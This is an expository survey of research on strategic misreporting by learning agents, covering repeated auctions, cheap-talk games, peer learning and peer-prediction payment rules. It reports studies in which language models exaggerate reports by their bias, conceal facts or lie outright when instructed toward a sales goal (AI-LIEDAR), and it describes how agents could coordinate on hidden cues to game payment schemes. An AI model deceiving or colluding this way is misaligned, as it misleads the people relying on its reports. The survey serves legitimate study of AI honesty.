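Suppose a user values an item at 0.4, her rival values it at 0.5, and both of their agents use multiplicative weights. If she tells her agent her true value, it nearly always loses. Kolumbus and Nisan show that she does better by claiming a value of 1. Her agent then wins almost every auction, even though her rival values the item more. The average price is about 0.27, so she gains about 0.13 each time she wins.

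The auction is still strategy-proof in any single round, but over many rounds the rival agent's bids depend on its experience in earlier rounds. An agent told that the item is worth 1 rarely bids below 0.5, so the rival's agent hardly ever wins and never learns to favour high bids. If the first agent's user had claimed a value only slightly above 0.5, the rival's agent would have won more of the early auctions with its higher bids and kept making them.

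"Overstate your value" is thus misleading advice to a bidder in a single second-price auction, but it can be good, though risky, advice to the user of a learning agent. When one user makes a very high claim, the price averages close to half the other user's claim. If the other user claimed 0.9, the price would average about 0.45, and the person who values the item at 0.4 would lose money overall.

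#### Why first-price auctions differ

In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so the higher-value bidder's agent learns to bid no more than it needs to win. If it bids well below the rival's value, the rival's agent can win at a profit and learns to bid higher. Both agents' bids therefore end up close to the lower value. With values of 1 and 0.5, the higher-value bidder wins and pays about 0.5, as it would if both bid truthfully in a second-price auction.

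Users therefore have no reason to mislead their agents, apart from a loss that vanishes in the long run. If the user with a value of 0.4 claimed 1, she would win at a price of about 0.5 and lose about 0.1 each time. Although users report their values truthfully to their agents, the agents still misreport those values to the auction by bidding lower when they can.

Kolumbus and Nisan prove this for two mean-based, regret-minimising agents with fixed values, assuming the overall pattern of bids settles down. They suspect that multiplicative weights doesn't need that assumption, but have not proved it. Minimising regret alone isn't enough. Two agents that both value the item at 1 could bid the same amount as each other in every round, using 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73 equally often. Neither would have any regret, because no single fixed bid would earn more, but the price would average only 0.46.

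The result also depends on having only one item for sale. Kolumbus and Nisan simulated a first-price auction for two advertising slots, one of which gets half as many clicks as the other. When two users both value a click at 1, one does best by claiming as high a value as possible and the other by claiming about 0.54. The users then keep 89% of the total value, compared with 69% if both tell their agents the truth. These figures come from a formula that fits the simulations well, but the researchers could not derive it.

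#### When learners do reach the truth

Feng, Guruganesh and colleagues (2020), in *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions*, report a more encouraging result for second-price auctions. Their bidders get new random values in every round, learn separately what to bid for each value, and begin with a long period of random bidding. After that period, each bidder bids its true value with high probability in every round.

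| | Second-price, Kolumbus and Nisan | First-price, Kolumbus and Nisan | Second-price, Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidders | Two | Two | Any number |
| Values | Fixed | Fixed | New random values each round |
| Learning rule | Multiplicative weights | Mean-based and regret-minimising; bids must settle into a stable pattern | Mean-based, separately for each value |
| Random bidding at the start | No | No | Yes |
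| Long-run result | High bidder wins below the second-highest value | High bidder wins at about the second-highest value | Bidders bid their true values with high probability |

Kolumbus and Nisan attribute the difference between Feng's result and their own second-price result to the initial random bidding in Feng's setting. But Feng's bidders also have changing values, so the two theorems alone don't show how much each condition contributes. Both conditions make rival bids more varied, so false bids lower a bidder's payoff more often.

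With two bidders and ten equally likely values, the theorem's guarantee requires about 7.7 million rounds of random bidding to bring one of its two error terms below 1%. Bidders in Feng's simulations converged much faster than the theory predicts. Practice against widely varying bids may therefore be a workable way to correct a bad habit that an agent learned from advice, though these experiments did not test this.

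#### Beyond auctions

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, show that users can gain by misleading their agents in many other games. Suppose one player in a two-player game has a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the other player does. If both agents minimise regret, that player's user can still gain by giving her agent false information. The theorem requires that she could get a different outcome by committing to a strategy before the other player chose, and that her agent accepts a wide enough range of false inputs.

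A false report to the agent works like such a commitment. Suppose two firms each have a production cost of 1/2 per unit, and the market price is 1 minus their total output. If both tell their agents the truth, each produces 1/6 and earns 1/36. If one firm tells its agent that its cost is 3/8, the agent produces 1/4. The other firm's agent responds by cutting its output to 1/8, which raises the lying firm's profit to 1/32. But the other firm has the same incentive to lie, and when both do, they end up claiming costs of 2/5 and earning 1/50 each, less than if both had been truthful.

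### Learning whose advice to follow

The agents in the auctions above learn only from payoffs, but researchers have also built reward-trained agents that ask each other what to do. *On Learning by Exchanging Advice* (Nunes and Oliveira, 2002) describes agents that each controlled the traffic lights at a separate simulated crossing. The agents used different learning algorithms and announced their best scores so far. When an agent was doing much worse than its best peer, it sent that peer a description of its own traffic and received a recommended share of green time. It then adjusted its behaviour towards the recommendation as though it were the correct answer.

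Advice often helped agents improve quickly, but some of it was harmful. A few agents had high scores because, by chance, they had never faced heavy traffic. When other agents asked them about it, they gave poor advice, but their scores made them look like experts. Nunes and Oliveira report that bad advice or blind reliance on advice could hinder learning, "sometimes beyond recovery". Their evidence was preliminary, with 30 trials under varying conditions, and none of the advisers was trying to mislead. Nunes and Oliveira hoped that agents would eventually learn whom to trust in which situation.

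Derstroff, Cerrato and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Learning*, built a system in which agents learn whom to trust. Several agents start as novices and train on separate copies of the same task, so no agent gains from another's failure. At each step:

1. The agent describes its situation to its peers. Each peer suggests the action it would take, and the agent adds its own choice to the list.
2. The agent gives each suggestion a score *v* and picks one with a probability proportional to exp(*v*/τ). The number τ, called the temperature, falls during training. With two suggestions that score 1 and 0, the agent picks the better one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 99% of the time at 0.2. It keeps trying less trusted peers early on, in case they have improved.
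3. The agent carries out the action and observes the reward *R* and its new situation *s*′.
4. It updates its trust in the peer whose suggestion it followed:

*v* ← (1 − α)*v* + α[*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

Here *Q* is the agent's own estimate of total future reward, *a*′ is the action it would choose next, and γ is a discount on future rewards. The learning rate α determines how much the latest result counts. Derstroff and colleagues set it at 0.99, so each update almost completely replaces the previous score.

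The agent can also score a suggestion directly with *Q* before trying it, or share a common table of trust scores with its peers. Scoring with *Q* works badly early in training, when the agent's estimates are poor and it may reject an expert's advice. In another version, the agent subtracts from the bracket what it expected its own preferred action to earn, so it trusts a peer only when the peer's advice does better than the agent expected to do alone. The main experiments combined all three kinds of score and used this subtraction.

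#### Unhelpful and hostile peers

In one experiment, an agent started in the middle of a grid and was rewarded only for reaching a goal somewhere on the border. A hostile peer always recommended moving away from the goal. Good and bad moves usually earned no immediate reward, so an agent could not have told them apart from immediate rewards alone. The *Q* term helps because positions further from the goal have a lower expected future reward. Despite the hostile peer, agents with trust scores learned better than an agent training alone.

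In another experiment, two learners had two advisers, an expert and a novice, neither of which was still learning. The novice gave arbitrary advice, and the learners soon avoided it. They also relied less on the expert once another agent had overtaken it.

Trust scores made much less difference when every peer was learning honestly. An agent training alone averaged 59.7 on a scale from 0 to 100 across four simulated robot tasks. An agent that picked at random among its peers' suggestions averaged 65.0, and the best system with trust scores averaged 68.2. Most of the benefit came from having a variety of suggestions rather than from knowing whom to trust. The differences between trust systems are uncertain because this comparison used only five runs of each.

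#### What the trust formula would do in an auction

Peer Learning agents chose movements and did not report private information, but a second-price auction can illustrate how their trust formula would treat misleading advice. Suppose an agent values the item at 30, the rival is equally likely to bid 15, 25 or 35, and an adviser always recommends bidding 20. Bidding 30 earns 15, 5 or 0, an average of about 6.7, while bidding 20 earns 15, 0 or 0, an average of 5.

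An agent that scored the adviser by payoff alone would see a steady profit and might think the advice was good. If it subtracted the payoff it expects from bidding 30, the adviser's score would average about −1.7, giving the agent a reason to distrust the adviser. But with α at 0.99, the score would mostly reflect the latest auction, so it would jump to about +8 whenever the rival bid 15. A much smaller α would average out this luck, but the agent would be slower to notice if a good adviser started giving bad advice.

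If the rival bid only 15 or 35, following the advice would never cost the agent anything. The adviser would then score as well on average as truthful reporting, at any learning rate, and the agent could keep following the advice until a rival bid of 25 made it costly.

### Recent experiments with imperfect advice

In *Agent Q-Mix* (2026), the reward-trained part of the system decides which language-model agents communicate with each other. The researchers replaced one of three agents with one that deliberately gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Accuracy fell by 2.86 percentage points, from 92.86% to 90.00%, while it fell by 8.57 to 10 points for three other ways of combining agents. The paper's explanation is that the system can learn to pass on less from an unreliable agent. These figures are all multiples of one seventieth, so the test may have had as few as 70 questions.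 In that case, the difference between these drops would be only four or five questions.

Well-meant advice can also hinder learning. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that learned to play a simple version of the video game Kangaroo almost perfectly by itself. When the researchers gave it a rule to always go up when on a ladder, it learned much less well. In a block-stacking task, an agent that asked for advice only when it was uncertain did better than it did without advice. The two tasks differ too much to show that the timing of the advice explains the different results.

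That agent measured its uncertainty by how evenly it spread its choices over the possible actions. This may be a poor guide to when a bidder needs advice. In Kolumbus and Nisan's second-price auctions, the losing bidder keeps spreading its bids over the whole range for ever, because every bid earns it nothing. By this measure it would always seem uncertain and would keep asking for advice. If an adviser recommended bidding below its value, the bidder would lose nothing by following the advice, so it would not learn to ignore that adviser.

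## When an agent gains by shading the truth

An agent that gives advice may gain from a false report when the person who acts on the advice wants something different from what the agent wants. Under a strategy-proof mechanism, by contrast, a false report never gets an agent a better outcome. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) uses the example of a rental platform that suggests nightly prices to hosts. Suppose the platform's agent knows from booking data which price is best for a host, but the platform wants her to charge a little more. The host sets the price after hearing from the agent, so the agent may gain by telling her something false.

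### The Crawford–Sobel model

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this problem in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In the standard example of their model, a sender observes a state ω, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The sender sends a cheap-talk message, and the receiver then chooses an action *a*. The receiver's payoff is −(*a* − ω)², so she wants her action to match the state. The sender's payoff is −(*a* − ω − *b*)², so it wants her action to be higher than the state by *b*, its *bias*. Both know *b*.

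In the rental example, let 0 stand for a best price of $50 and 1 for a best price of $150. With a bias of 0.12, the platform's agent wants the host to charge $12 more than is best for her.

Suppose the sender always tells the truth and the receiver believes it. The sender could then get any action by reporting that number. If the state is 0.40 and the sender wants an action of 0.52, it gains by reporting 0.52 instead of the truth. If the receiver learns to subtract 0.12 from every report, the sender does better by reporting 0.64. Whatever fixed amount the receiver subtracts, the sender gains by adding that amount plus 0.12 to the true state. A sender with this bias therefore can't reveal the exact state in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy.

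Vaguer messages can survive. Suppose the sender only says "low" if the state is below some boundary *t*, and "high" if it is above. The receiver responds with the middle of the interval, which is *t*/2 after "low" and (1 + *t*)/2 after "high". A sender whose state is exactly *t* must like these two actions equally, or senders just to one side of the boundary would switch messages. Its ideal action, *t* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between them:

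*t* + *b* = (1 + 2*t*)/4, which gives *t* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

With a bias of 0.12, the boundary between "low" and "high" is at 0.26, and the receiver chooses 0.13 after "low" and 0.63 after "high". A sender that sees a state of 0.20 would like an action of 0.32. That is 0.19 away from 0.13 but 0.31 away from 0.63, so it truthfully reports "low". It would still like to exaggerate slightly, but saying "high" would raise the action too far.

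With more than two intervals, the same condition at every boundary makes each interval 4*b* longer than the one below it. If the lowest has length ℓ, then *N* intervals have a total length of *N*ℓ + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*. This total must equal 1 and ℓ must be positive, so *N* intervals are possible only if

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

For a bias of 0.12, the left side is 0.48 with two intervals and 1.44 with three, so two is the maximum. At a bias of 0.25 or more, only one interval is possible. Any number of intervals below the maximum also gives an equilibrium. With a single interval, the messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them, which economists call *babbling*.

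Vagueness hurts both sides. In the two-interval equilibrium, the average squared error, measured from the action each agent wants, is 0.035 for the receiver and 0.050 for the sender. If the sender could commit to telling the truth, these errors would fall to 0 and 0.014. But the sender chooses its message after seeing the state, and it would gain by exaggerating if the receiver believed it.

### Language models as advisers

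In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) used language models as senders. Each prompt gave the model the state, the bias and the sender's goal, and asked for one short message. One version of the prompt was neutral, another told the model to maximise its own payoff, and a third stressed accuracy and honesty. The researchers used the same 200 states for every combination of model, bias and prompt version.

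The researchers registered a plan in advance for four models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. They later added four reasoning models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. The study totaled 39,569 calls, including further tests. Llama broke the required format so often that they left it out of the averages.

The receiver was a statistical program called a decoder. It learned how a model's other messages related to the true states, then estimated the state behind each new message. The researchers scored how informative the messages were from 0 (they reveal nothing about the state) to 1 (they reveal it fully).

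| Bias | Most intervals possible in equilibrium | Informativeness in that equilibrium | Informativeness of the models' messages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Full revelation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 1.8 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 2.8 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 3.9 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 4.5 |

The models' messages conveyed 1.8 to 4.5 times as much information as they would have in the most informative equilibrium. The ratio grows with the bias because equilibrium messages become much vaguer, while the models' messages become only slightly less informative.

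However, the models typically added their bias to the state they reported, so a model with a bias of 0.12 would report 0.52 for a state of 0.40. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of the state plus the bias. That figure combines reports from all three versions of the prompt, so the models apparently exaggerated even when told that honesty was important. The version of the prompt made almost no difference to how much they revealed.

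The pattern must have been less regular at higher biases. Informativeness was 0.82 at a bias of 0.12, but it would have stayed close to 1 if the exaggeration had been constant, because a receiver can subtract a constant exaggeration to recover the true value.

#### Telling the models how many intervals to use

In another test, the researchers told the models that the equilibrium divides the states into a given number of intervals. They then checked whether the text of each message stated an interval correctly. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so in 20% to 64%. The four models without extended reasoning almost never did.

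The researchers also gave the models a number that was too high by two, so no equilibrium matched it. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the number and stated an interval from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of its messages, which suggests that it sometimes worked out the answer for itself. Every other model did so in at most 2% of its messages. GPT-5.5 often followed the impossible number and sent labels such as "Interval 9". It may have calculated the intervals in the first test, or just applied a standard formula to whatever number it received. That formula probably appears in the models' training data.

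Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models can be strategically vague but have no tendency to be, since none of them adopted the equilibrium without the hint. But they add that vagueness would not have reduced the models' losses. The decoder adjusted to each model's habits, so a model that revealed everything lost only the square of its bias, and a vaguer model lost more. Giving the models the correct number of intervals increased their own losses in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias.

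The prompts said only that a receiver would read the message and choose an action, without describing this decoder. If a model expected the receiver to believe it, its best option was to add exactly *b*, because the receiver would then choose the sender's ideal action. So the results fit a model that tries to gain by exaggerating just as well as they fit one with no inclination to act strategically. An experiment with receivers who visibly believe or discount the reports could distinguish between these two explanations.

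#### Why the decoder matters

The decoder also affected how honest the models appeared. One version compared messages by their general meaning, so it couldn't recover a value from a message such as "0.0592" and treated nearly complete revelation as babbling.

The researchers' registered decoder took the first number in each message. This worked for plain numbers, but it read "Interval 7" as 7 and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" as 0.51, and put both on the same scale. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated a correct interval in 80% of its messages after the hint, yet the registered decoder found only two intervals and scored informativeness at 0.17. A corrected decoder found six intervals and a score of 0.54, close to the equilibrium value of 0.53. The researchers caught the error by checking the text of the messages, and they recommend the same check for any benchmark that relies on a trained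 decoder.

### Is a constant exaggeration honest?

A report of 0.52 is false when the state is 0.40, but a false report does not necessarily deceive anyone. *Truth and Deception* (2026), which builds on Sobel's 2020 work on lying and deception, distinguishes whether a message is false relative to the language from what beliefs it causes. A constant exaggeration is false relative to the language, but whether it deceives depends on what the receiver knows.

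The table gives the average squared errors for a bias of 0.12. In the first two rows, the sender always adds 0.12 to the state. The table leaves out the highest states, where adding 0.12 would take the report above 1.

| Receiver and messages | Action when the state is 0.40 | Receiver's average loss | Sender's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes the exaggerated report | 0.52 | 0.014 | 0 |
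| Subtracts 0.12 from it | 0.40 | 0 | 0.014 |
| Two-interval equilibrium | 0.63 | 0.035 | 0.050 |
| Ignores all messages | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.098 |

A naive host believes the platform's agent and charges $12 too much, which is exactly the price the platform wants. An informed host subtracts $12 and charges the right price. Even the naive host does better on average than she would in the two-interval equilibrium, where the agent says nothing false but tells her very little. A receiver who cares only about her own decisions may therefore prefer precise but exaggerated advice to advice that is truthful but vague.

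The informed host needs to know both the size of the bias and that the agent adds it. If she knows the size but thinks the agent is equally likely to be honest or to add 0.12, her best response is to subtract 0.06, which leaves her estimate 0.06 too high or too low each time. Other agents' exaggeration then hurts an honest agent, because she discounts its reports too. Exaggeration also does more harm when she compares advisers, because the agent with the largest bias appears to have the best news.

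In the model from *Truth and Deception*, penalizing the sender for departing from the literal meaning of words reduces exaggeration. But if the available language describes the state imperfectly, a heavier penalty makes the sender pass on more of the language's errors. An agent that keeps closely to an approved wording may therefore mislead the receiver in cases the wording doesn't fit.

### Agents with something to hide

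Earlier experiments gave language models a goal and an inconvenient fact instead of a number to report. In *AI-LIEDAR*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2024) wrote 60 scenarios in which truthfulness conflicted with the agent's instructions, such as selling a car with known flaws. The instructions included the negative fact, a motive to lie, a motive not to lie, and a statement that the other party didn't know the fact. GPT-4o played the other party and asked questions.

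Across 2,160 simulated conversations, each of the six models was truthful less than half the time. The models were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o, two Mixtral models and two Llama 3 models, all of which are now old. Another copy of GPT-4o judged the conversations, and on a sample of 120 it agreed with the majority of three human annotators 85% of the time.

A report is "truthful" here only if it reveals all the relevant information. Su and colleagues distinguish falsification, which contradicts the facts, from partial lies, which include concealing a fact and answering evasively. The Crawford–Sobel model suggests that evasive answers are to be expected, since a sender that says "high" instead of 0.52 is also being vague in its own interest. Models told partial lies more often when they had to protect an organisation's reputation. When the goal was concrete, such as making a sale, they tended either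 to tell the whole truth or to lie outright.

When the researchers told GPT-4o that giving false information was the best way to achieve its goal, its falsification rate rose by 40%. Telling models that honesty was the top priority made them lie less but also achieve their goals less often, and some still lied.

These results may differ from the near-complete revelation in *Truthful AI Advisors* because the two studies used different tasks and models. Su and colleagues designed their scenarios to provoke deception and caution that these scenarios don't represent ordinary use. Their agents had a specific fact to hide and could fail at a task by disclosing it, while the models in the later study had a number, a formula and no stated penalty for being precise. Because of these differences, the two studies can't show whether newer models have become more honest.

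### People as senders and receivers

People also reveal more than the theory predicts. Cai and Wang tested the Crawford–Sobel model in the laboratory in *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2006). They found that senders revealed less as their interests diverged from the receivers', but still more than in the most informative equilibrium. Condorelli and Furlan write in *Cheap Talking Algorithms* (2023) that such over-communication is common in experiments with human participants.

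Language models also show both patterns. Their ratios of 1.8 to 4.5 come from one set of biases and one measure of information, so it would be unwise to conclude that they over-communicate more than people do.

Economists have studied limited strategic reasoning as one explanation for human behaviour. The simplest receiver believes every message. A sender who reasons one step ahead expects this and adds exactly its bias to the true state, and a receiver who reasons one step further subtracts it. In equilibrium, each side correctly anticipates the other, but people may stop after a step or two. The models' usual report, the state plus the bias, is what a sender would choose after one step. This doesn't prove the models reasoned this way, since a model could add the two numbers just because both are in the prompt.

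Human receivers don't reliably correct for a sender's bias. Lorè and Heydari (2026), in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, cite experiments in which receivers trusted messages too much despite knowing the sender's incentives, and others in which receivers trusted messages too little. Language models may be credulous too, since many gave up correct quiz answers when their peers disagreed. An exaggeration that would be harmless to an ideal receiver could therefore mislead many real ones.

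### Advisers who compete for attention

An adviser may also lie to gain influence, even if it doesn't care what the receiver decides. *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence* (Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues, 2021) analyses a game in which a client bets on whether a lottery will come up black or white. Two advisers see the same evidence about the odds, and each wants only to be the one the client follows. In each round the client follows one adviser, hears what both recommend and then sees the result.

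The client gives each adviser a weight. After each round, she multiplies it by the square of the probability that the adviser gave to the winning colour, then rescales the two weights to add up to 1. Suppose the favoured adviser has a weight of 0.8 and puts the chance of black at 5/9. If the ignored adviser, with a weight of 0.2, says the same, the weights don't change and the client keeps ignoring it. If it declares that white is certain and white wins, its weight before rescaling stays at 0.2 while the other's falls to about 0.16, so the client switches to it. If black wins, the ignored adviser's weight falls to zero, but the client was already ignoring it.

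Kurvers and colleagues find that an adviser does best by staying close to the truth when the client favours its advice and lying when she ignores it. They tested this strategy in seven experiments, in which 802 people acted as clients for 20 rounds. Both advisers were programmed, one to be always honest and the other to be strategic. The strategic adviser lied only when the client had ignored it and the evidence was weak, and it expressed only moderate confidence in those lies. It consistently gained more influence than the honest adviser, although its recommendations were never more likely to be correct. It also won over groups, whether they voted anonymously or discussed their choice.

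The experiments show that people reward this kind of lying, but they don't show that human advisers lie more when ignored, because no human gave advice. The models in *Truthful AI Advisors* had no rival and no future rounds, so we can't infer from their results how they would behave when competing for a user. Reward-trained agents that choose advisers by recent success, such as those in Derstroff's Peer Learning system, might be vulnerable to the same strategy. An adviser that contradicts the agent's favourite adviser and happens to be right can raise its score sharply, while one that agrees gives the agent no reason to switch.

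### Senders and receivers trained by reward

Condorelli and Furlan let two reward-trained agents learn the Crawford–Sobel game from scratch. The state could take six evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. The sender learned a value for each message in each state, and the receiver learned a value for each action after each message. Both experimented widely at first and less over time. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias.

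In nearly all cases, the agents came very close to an equilibrium, and they communicated less as the bias grew. For biases between 0.1 and 0.3, they reached the best or second-best equilibrium. Above 0.3, babbling was the only equilibrium. These learners therefore followed the theory much more closely than people or language models do.

The agents sometimes revealed less than the theory allows. With states 0.2 apart, complete honesty is an equilibrium up to a bias of 0.1, because the smallest possible exaggeration, 0.2, would miss the sender's ideal by at least as much as the truth does. Yet the agents revealed everything only when the bias was close to zero. Agents that experimented for longer came closer to the best equilibrium.

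Calvano and colleagues replaced the learning receiver with one who always knows the sender's current strategy and responds optimally. A sender with no bias learned to communicate well even if its messages were meaningless at first. In simulations with 21 states, it always achieved at least 98% of the possible gain from communication.

It never reached 100% because of its own experimentation. The receiver knows that any message might be a random trial, so she chooses an action a little closer to the middle of the range than the message suggests. The sender learns to exaggerate to offset her caution, and eventually uses the same message for several extreme states. An agent can thus learn to misreport even when it and the receiver want exactly the same thing.

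A biased sender never settled on a strategy. Calvano and colleagues prove that none of the Crawford–Sobel equilibria is stable for their learner once the bias is larger than half the distance between neighbouring states. In their simulations, with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the sender used the same message or messages in the highest states. In each lower state, it kept learning to send the message it used in a higher state. Once a message was no longer used, the receiver treated it as uninformative and responded with a middling action. The sender then began using that message in middling states, and the cycle continued.

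These shifting messages still carried more information than the best equilibrium, and both sides earned more. This seems to contradict Condorelli and Furlan's result, but the set-ups differ in several ways. Condorelli and Furlan's agents eventually stopped experimenting, while the sender in the other study always kept experimenting a little, which prevents that study's equilibria from lasting. The receivers also differ, and Calvano and colleagues expect less informative results when the receiver learns more slowly than the sender, because the sender would be adapting to habits she had already dropped.

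These reward-trained senders are hard to call honest or dishonest, because their messages have no meaning until the receiver learns to interpret them. Calvano and colleagues also tried versions with a natural vocabulary, in which either some receivers took messages literally or the sender received a small penalty for departing from the literal meaning. The sender then learned to use the natural words, but the overall pattern of communication stayed the same.

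### Can a receiver rely on a sender's habits?

A receiver can correct for an exaggeration only if she can tell how large it currently is. The ideal receiver in Calvano's simulations could follow every change in the sender's language, but a host who reads one price suggestion a day could not.

Two studies from 2026 examine how steady language models' strategies are when the models can exchange cheap talk. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had pairs of agents play four games for ten rounds, choosing between two actions in each round. One was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The agents were four small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

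Without messages, agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time. When they could exchange a one-sentence message before each round, this fell to 18.9%. Most of the drop came from Qwen 2.5 7B and Granite 3.3 8B, which had switched back and forth in almost every round without messages. Falcon 3 7B and Gemma 2 9B changed much less. Messages made play significantly steadier in 71 of 96 combinations of model, game and story, and less steady in five. Average payoffs also rose. Lorè and Heydari had earlier found a similar effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma alone.

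Steadier play is not evidence of truthful reporting. Neither study measured whether agents did what they promised in their messages, and a steady agent could repeat the same false promise in every round. The messages were also about what the agents would do, not about private information.

It is still untested whether a model would keep adding the same exaggeration over a long exchange, or would add more once it noticed that the receiver had begun to subtract it. Hasani Balyani and colleagues asked each model about each state only once under each combination of bias and prompt, at a low temperature and with no memory of earlier messages.

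## Paying for honest reports that cannot be checked

The host on the rental platform has to guess how far the agent exaggerates, because it faces no penalty for exaggerating. She could instead make its pay depend on what it reports. If the truth comes out later, as it does with a weather forecast, she can pay for accuracy. But often nobody learns the truth. Suppose a city's education office has recordings of many lessons and asks two AI agents whether each lesson was well taught. The office can't check the answers without watching the lessons itself, so it can only compare the two agents' answers.

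*Peer prediction* pays each agent based on how its report compares with other agents' reports. The simplest version pays agents whenever they agree. This is a bad idea because two agents can earn more by saying yes to everything than by reporting honestly, since honest agents sometimes disagree.

### The correlated agreement rule

For yes/no questions, Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a remedy in 2013, now known as the *correlated agreement* rule. An agent receives 1 if its answer matches the other agent's answer about the same lesson, and loses 1 if it matches the other agent's answer about a different lesson. Two agents that always say yes match in both comparisons, so the gain and loss cancel and they earn nothing.

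Suppose the two agents' private judgments match on 80% of lessons, and each judges half of the lessons good. Their judgments of two different lessons are unrelated, so they match half the time by chance. The table gives each agent's average payment per lesson.

| What the agents do | Agreement on the same lesson | Agreement across lessons | Payment to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report truthfully | 80% | 50% | 0.3 |
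| Both always say yes | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| One is truthful, one always says yes | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| One is truthful, one reverses its answers | 20% | 50% | −0.3 |
| Both reverse their answers | 80% | 50% | 0.3 |
| Both say yes if the lesson was in the morning | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

Suppose another agent advises "say yes to everything, it's safer". If only one agent follows this advice, it gives up 0.3 per lesson. If both follow it, each earns 0, and neither can earn more by returning to the truth on its own, because any answer earns 0 on average against a peer that always says yes. So the payment gives an agent a reason to ignore this advice only if it expects its peer to ignore it too.

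If only one agent follows advice to reverse every answer, it earns 0.6 less. If both follow it, they earn the same 0.3 as two honest agents, and an agent that switches back to honest reports earns 0.6 less. The office can't detect the reversal from the pattern of agreement. If it knew that most lessons were good, it could detect the reversal because most reports would be negative. In this example, good and bad lessons are equally common, so it would have to watch a few lessons itself.

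With more than two agents, the office can pay each one by comparing its report with that of a randomly chosen peer. If a share *s* of the peers reverse their answers, an honest agent earns 0.3 × (1 − 2*s*) and an agent that reverses earns the negative of that. With 30% of peers misled, an honest agent still earns 0.12. If more than half are misled, an honest agent loses money, and an agent that cares only about its payment should join the majority.

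The last row of the table is more worrying, because agents earn more there by following the misleading advice than by telling the truth. Proofs that honesty is best under this rule rule this out by assuming that, apart from chance, an agent's answer depends only on its judgment of the question. But an agent that watches a lesson also sees the time of day, the subject and the size of the class, and agents could use any of these as a code to coordinate their answers. Two language models might even give matching answers without planning to. If both mistake a confident teacher for a good one, they will often agree and earn well with reports that are truthful but wrong.

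### Agents that learn from the payment

An agent that doesn't reason about the rule could still learn from its payments. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) analyses two agents that answer a series of yes-or-no questions. Each payment depends on the peer's answers to the current and previous questions. An agent can answer each question truthfully, give the opposite answer, or say yes or no regardless of what it believes.

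If each agent sticks to one strategy throughout, there are three kinds of equilibrium: both report truthfully, both report the opposite of what they see, or both ignore what they see. The first two pay equally well and the third pays nothing. Whether learning agents avoid the third depends on how they learn.

Minimising regret does not guarantee honest reports. Two agents that always say yes earn nothing, but they have no regret because every other option would also have earned nothing against a peer that always says yes. Feng and colleagues prove that for any payment rule based on a fixed number of past questions, some regret-minimising agents never use their private information.

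Their positive result covers a narrower family of agents. Such an agent keeps a running total of what each option would have earned, and these totals alone determine how likely it is to choose each option. The formula that turns totals into probabilities must meet these conditions:

- It stays the same over time and does not favour any option by name.
- An option with a higher total never gets a lower probability.
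- As one option's lead grows without limit, its probability approaches 1, and the chance of choosing anything else falls fast enough that the sum of these chances over ever larger leads is finite.

Multiplicative weights with a fixed learning rate meets all of these conditions. If the agents' private signals are also independent from one question to the next, and each kind of match is more likely than each kind of mismatch, both agents are certain to eventually settle on reporting their signals truthfully or on reversing them.

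The agents avoid the uninformative equilibrium because its payments cancel. An agent that always says yes gains 1 whenever its peer says yes, but loses 1 if its peer said yes to the previous question, so its total never goes above 1. The totals for telling the truth and for reversing it always add up to zero, so when one falls, the other rises. If one agent leans towards truth and the other towards reversing, both do badly and at least one changes course. Once both lean the same way, each round usually strengthens that leaning. Learning is easier here than in second-price auctions, where a losing bidder earns nothing whatever it bids.

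However, Feng and colleagues count two agents that both reverse their reports as having converged to the truth, since payments of this kind cannot distinguish reversed reports from truthful ones without further information. Early luck decides whether the agents end up truthful or reversed. Early advice probably could too, because two agents that began with a strong habit of reversing would reinforce that habit in each other. With many separate pairs of agents, some could end up truthful and others reversed.

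The speed condition fixes a gap in the 2022 version's proof. Without this condition, both agents still become ever more likely to choose the same informative option, but the proof doesn't rule out occasional lapses continuing forever. The simulations don't help settle this. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their code generated signals that violate the theorem's correlation condition, and that their measure could count agents that settled on always saying yes as having converged.

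### Language models that judge each other's judgments

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, apply peer prediction to language models. One model answers questions, and three others judge whether each answer is correct. The system pays the judges with a different formula, which works as follows:

1. Divide a batch of answers into two parts.
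2. For a pair of judges, count the answers in each part that both call correct (*a*), that both call incorrect (*d*), and that they disagree about in each direction (*b* and *c*).
3. Calculate *ad* − *bc* for each part and multiply the two results.
4. Add up these products over all of a judge's peers.

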